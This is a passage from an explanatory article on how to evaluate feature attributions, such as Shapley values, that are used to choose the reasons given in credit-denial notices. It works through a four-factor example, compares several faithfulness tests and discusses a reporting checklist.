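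From January 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and let them correct errors, as Crosman explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A list of data doesn't show which items mattered, so it can't replace the principal reasons.

### The test implied by a bank's procedure

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

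1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. For example, several measures of credit history can form one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the difference in score between the applicant and the reference. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logit of the default probability.
4. Name the k factors with the largest Shapley values.

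Shanklin and colleagues derived a test that ranks notices in exactly the same order. It replaces a random group of factors, D, with their reference values and computes

correlation(drop in score, share of the named factors that are in D)

A notice does well if replacing more of its named factors goes with larger drops. The probability of choosing a particular group is proportional to

1 / (C(m, d) · d · (m − d))

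where m is the number of factors, d is the number in the group, and C(m, d) is the number of groups of that size. This favours very small and very large groups. For notices of equal length, the correlation rises in a straight line with the average Shapley value of the named factors.

In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for history and utilisation, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice with two reasons therefore names missed payments and inquiries. That notice has a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.43 for one naming history and utilisation.

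Other tests would choose different notices:

| Reasons named | Average Shapley value | Average drop from correcting one reason | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| History, utilisation | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| History, missed payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Single corrections favour history and utilisation, because correcting either one removes the whole joint effect of 4. Comprehensiveness favours history and missed payments, because correcting both removes 4 + 3. Sufficiency favours missed payments and inquiries, as the bank's procedure does, because these two add the most when the other factors are at their reference values.

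### Which of the bank's choices have support?

Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to use a reference profile near the approval cut-off. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, with each feature at a favourable 75th percentile.

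The choice of reference profile can change the main reason given for a denial. Suppose a denied applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. Barely approved applicants average 25 and 30, so the shortfalls are 15 and 10, and income ranks first. Against a stronger reference profile with 30 and 50 points, the shortfalls are 20 and 30, and payment history ranks first.

The legal case for a reference near the cut-off is weaker than the practical one. The rule permits such a reference but does not require it, because one of the two methods in the official interpretation uses barely approved applicants and the other uses the average of all applicants.

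The wording of the rule also limits the choice of attribution method. Reasons must relate only to factors that the model actually scored, so a method that can credit an unused factor is risky. Causal integrated gradients can give such credit, and so can SHAP when it averages over applicants with similar known values. Shapley values computed with a single reference give an unused factor zero credit.

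How to treat interactions is still an open question. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is useful for sharing out a total. But a notice doesn't have to state amounts, so the rule gives no reason to divide the effect. If the applicant's utilisation record is wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, yet a notice that names only missed payments and inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check that record.

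Ranking factors by single corrections is also incomplete, since it would give no credit to two factors that can each trigger the same penalty. The lender in the four-factor example could avoid this problem by naming every factor, but with twenty factors it would have to choose. Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and aggregation for future work, so they haven't justified using a correlation here.

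### Are the tests reliable enough?

Some researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for graph neural networks.

The low correlations between removal tests support this pessimism, and even a test that suits the purpose can be noisy or rely on unrealistic inputs. These problems are probably less severe for credit models than for image models. With ten factors, a lender can run the model on all 1,024 combinations of applicant and reference values, which eliminates sampling error. Some combinations may still describe impossible applicants, although grouping related columns into one factor helps.

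Other researchers have looked for a single correct criterion. In a later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people take from it. The logical definition of relevance is another candidate. The example with attributions A, B and C makes a universal criterion hard to defend, because choosing one of the three tests would leave the other two tests' questions unanswered, and people may have good reasons to ask them. A single criterion could still work for a single use, and a regulator could impose one.

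If the test depends on the use, a lender could choose whichever test favours its notices. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify each of their choices. Fixing those choices before seeing the results would also help.

### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Items 1 to 3 cover the model and the output being explained, how features are defined and displayed, and the baseline. Items 4 to 7 cover how features are removed, the path or sampling scheme, the rules of fair credit the method satisfies, and the approximation error.

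The last three items cover the evidence. Item 8 requires at least one randomisation check, using either random weights or a model trained on shuffled labels. Item 9 requires at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability, such as max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by up to a distance r. Item 10 covers the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

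Sarpong and Commey's own example of a completed checklist for a credit model doesn't fully satisfy item 9, because it reports an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability. Infidelity is a squared error and the output is a probability of default, so 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The example also applies infidelity with random noise to SHAP values. That version of the formula needs slopes, but SHAP values are contributions, and the example doesn't mention converting them.

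Item 9 also has a loophole. Supporters of A, B and C could each report the one faithfulness test that their attribution wins. Sarpong and Commey recommend several metrics elsewhere in their survey, and the checklist would be stronger if it required them. Here is what a report could state for the applicant with four factors:

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Log-odds of default for one refused applicant, 9.5 above the reference |
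| Features | Four factors, with signed attributions and no rescaling |
| Baseline | One approved profile near the cut-off, with its values listed |
| Attribution | Exact Shapley values from all 16 combinations: history 2, utilisation 2, missed payments 3, inquiries 2.5 |
| Completeness error | 0 |
| Perturbations | Reference values replace all the columns in a factor together |
| Metric settings | Two reasons; infidelity averaged over the four single replacements |
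| Results | Infidelity 2.0; comprehensiveness 5.5 (best possible 7.0); sufficiency 4.0 (best possible 4.0) |
| Disagreements | Comprehensiveness favours missed payments with history or utilisation; single corrections favour history with utilisation |
| Not tested | Stability; randomisation; other reference profiles |

Without the line on disagreements, a lender could report only that its notice had the best possible sufficiency.

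When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey also suggest checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and ways of removing features. The next step is to estimate each method's approximation error by running it with more steps or samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is a real difference between the methods.

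### Choosing tests for three common purposes

A developer looking for a bug wants to find every input that the model wrongly relies on. Planted clues are a good test of the attribution method, but they should resemble the suspected bug, because a method that detects reliance on watermarks may still miss reliance on hue. On the developer's own model, deletion is more useful than insertion, which doesn't lower a method's score for missing duplicate evidence. Comparing attributions with boxes drawn by people won't help if the bug lies outside the boxes. Once an attribution has highlighted a suspicious feature, the developer can change that feature and rerun the model to check whether it matters.

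When a lender sends someone a notice explaining a decision, the attribution tests should use the model that made the decision. ROAR is unsuitable because it retrains the model. The tests should also use the short list of reasons in the notice, because a full deletion curve also depends on the order of factors that the notice doesn't name. The lender can test the list by replacing the named factors with reference values, one at a time and together. Completeness matters only if the notice states how much each factor contributed.

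Researchers comparing attribution methods need results that don't depend on one favourable setting. They can combine planted clues with removal tests, use several replacements, and include a random ranking as a control. Sarpong and Commey say that anyone who claims a new method is generally better should identify which failure it fixes and what it gives up. Changing one choice at a time also helps. Kavak and Wachinger, for example, varied the path but kept the baselines the same.
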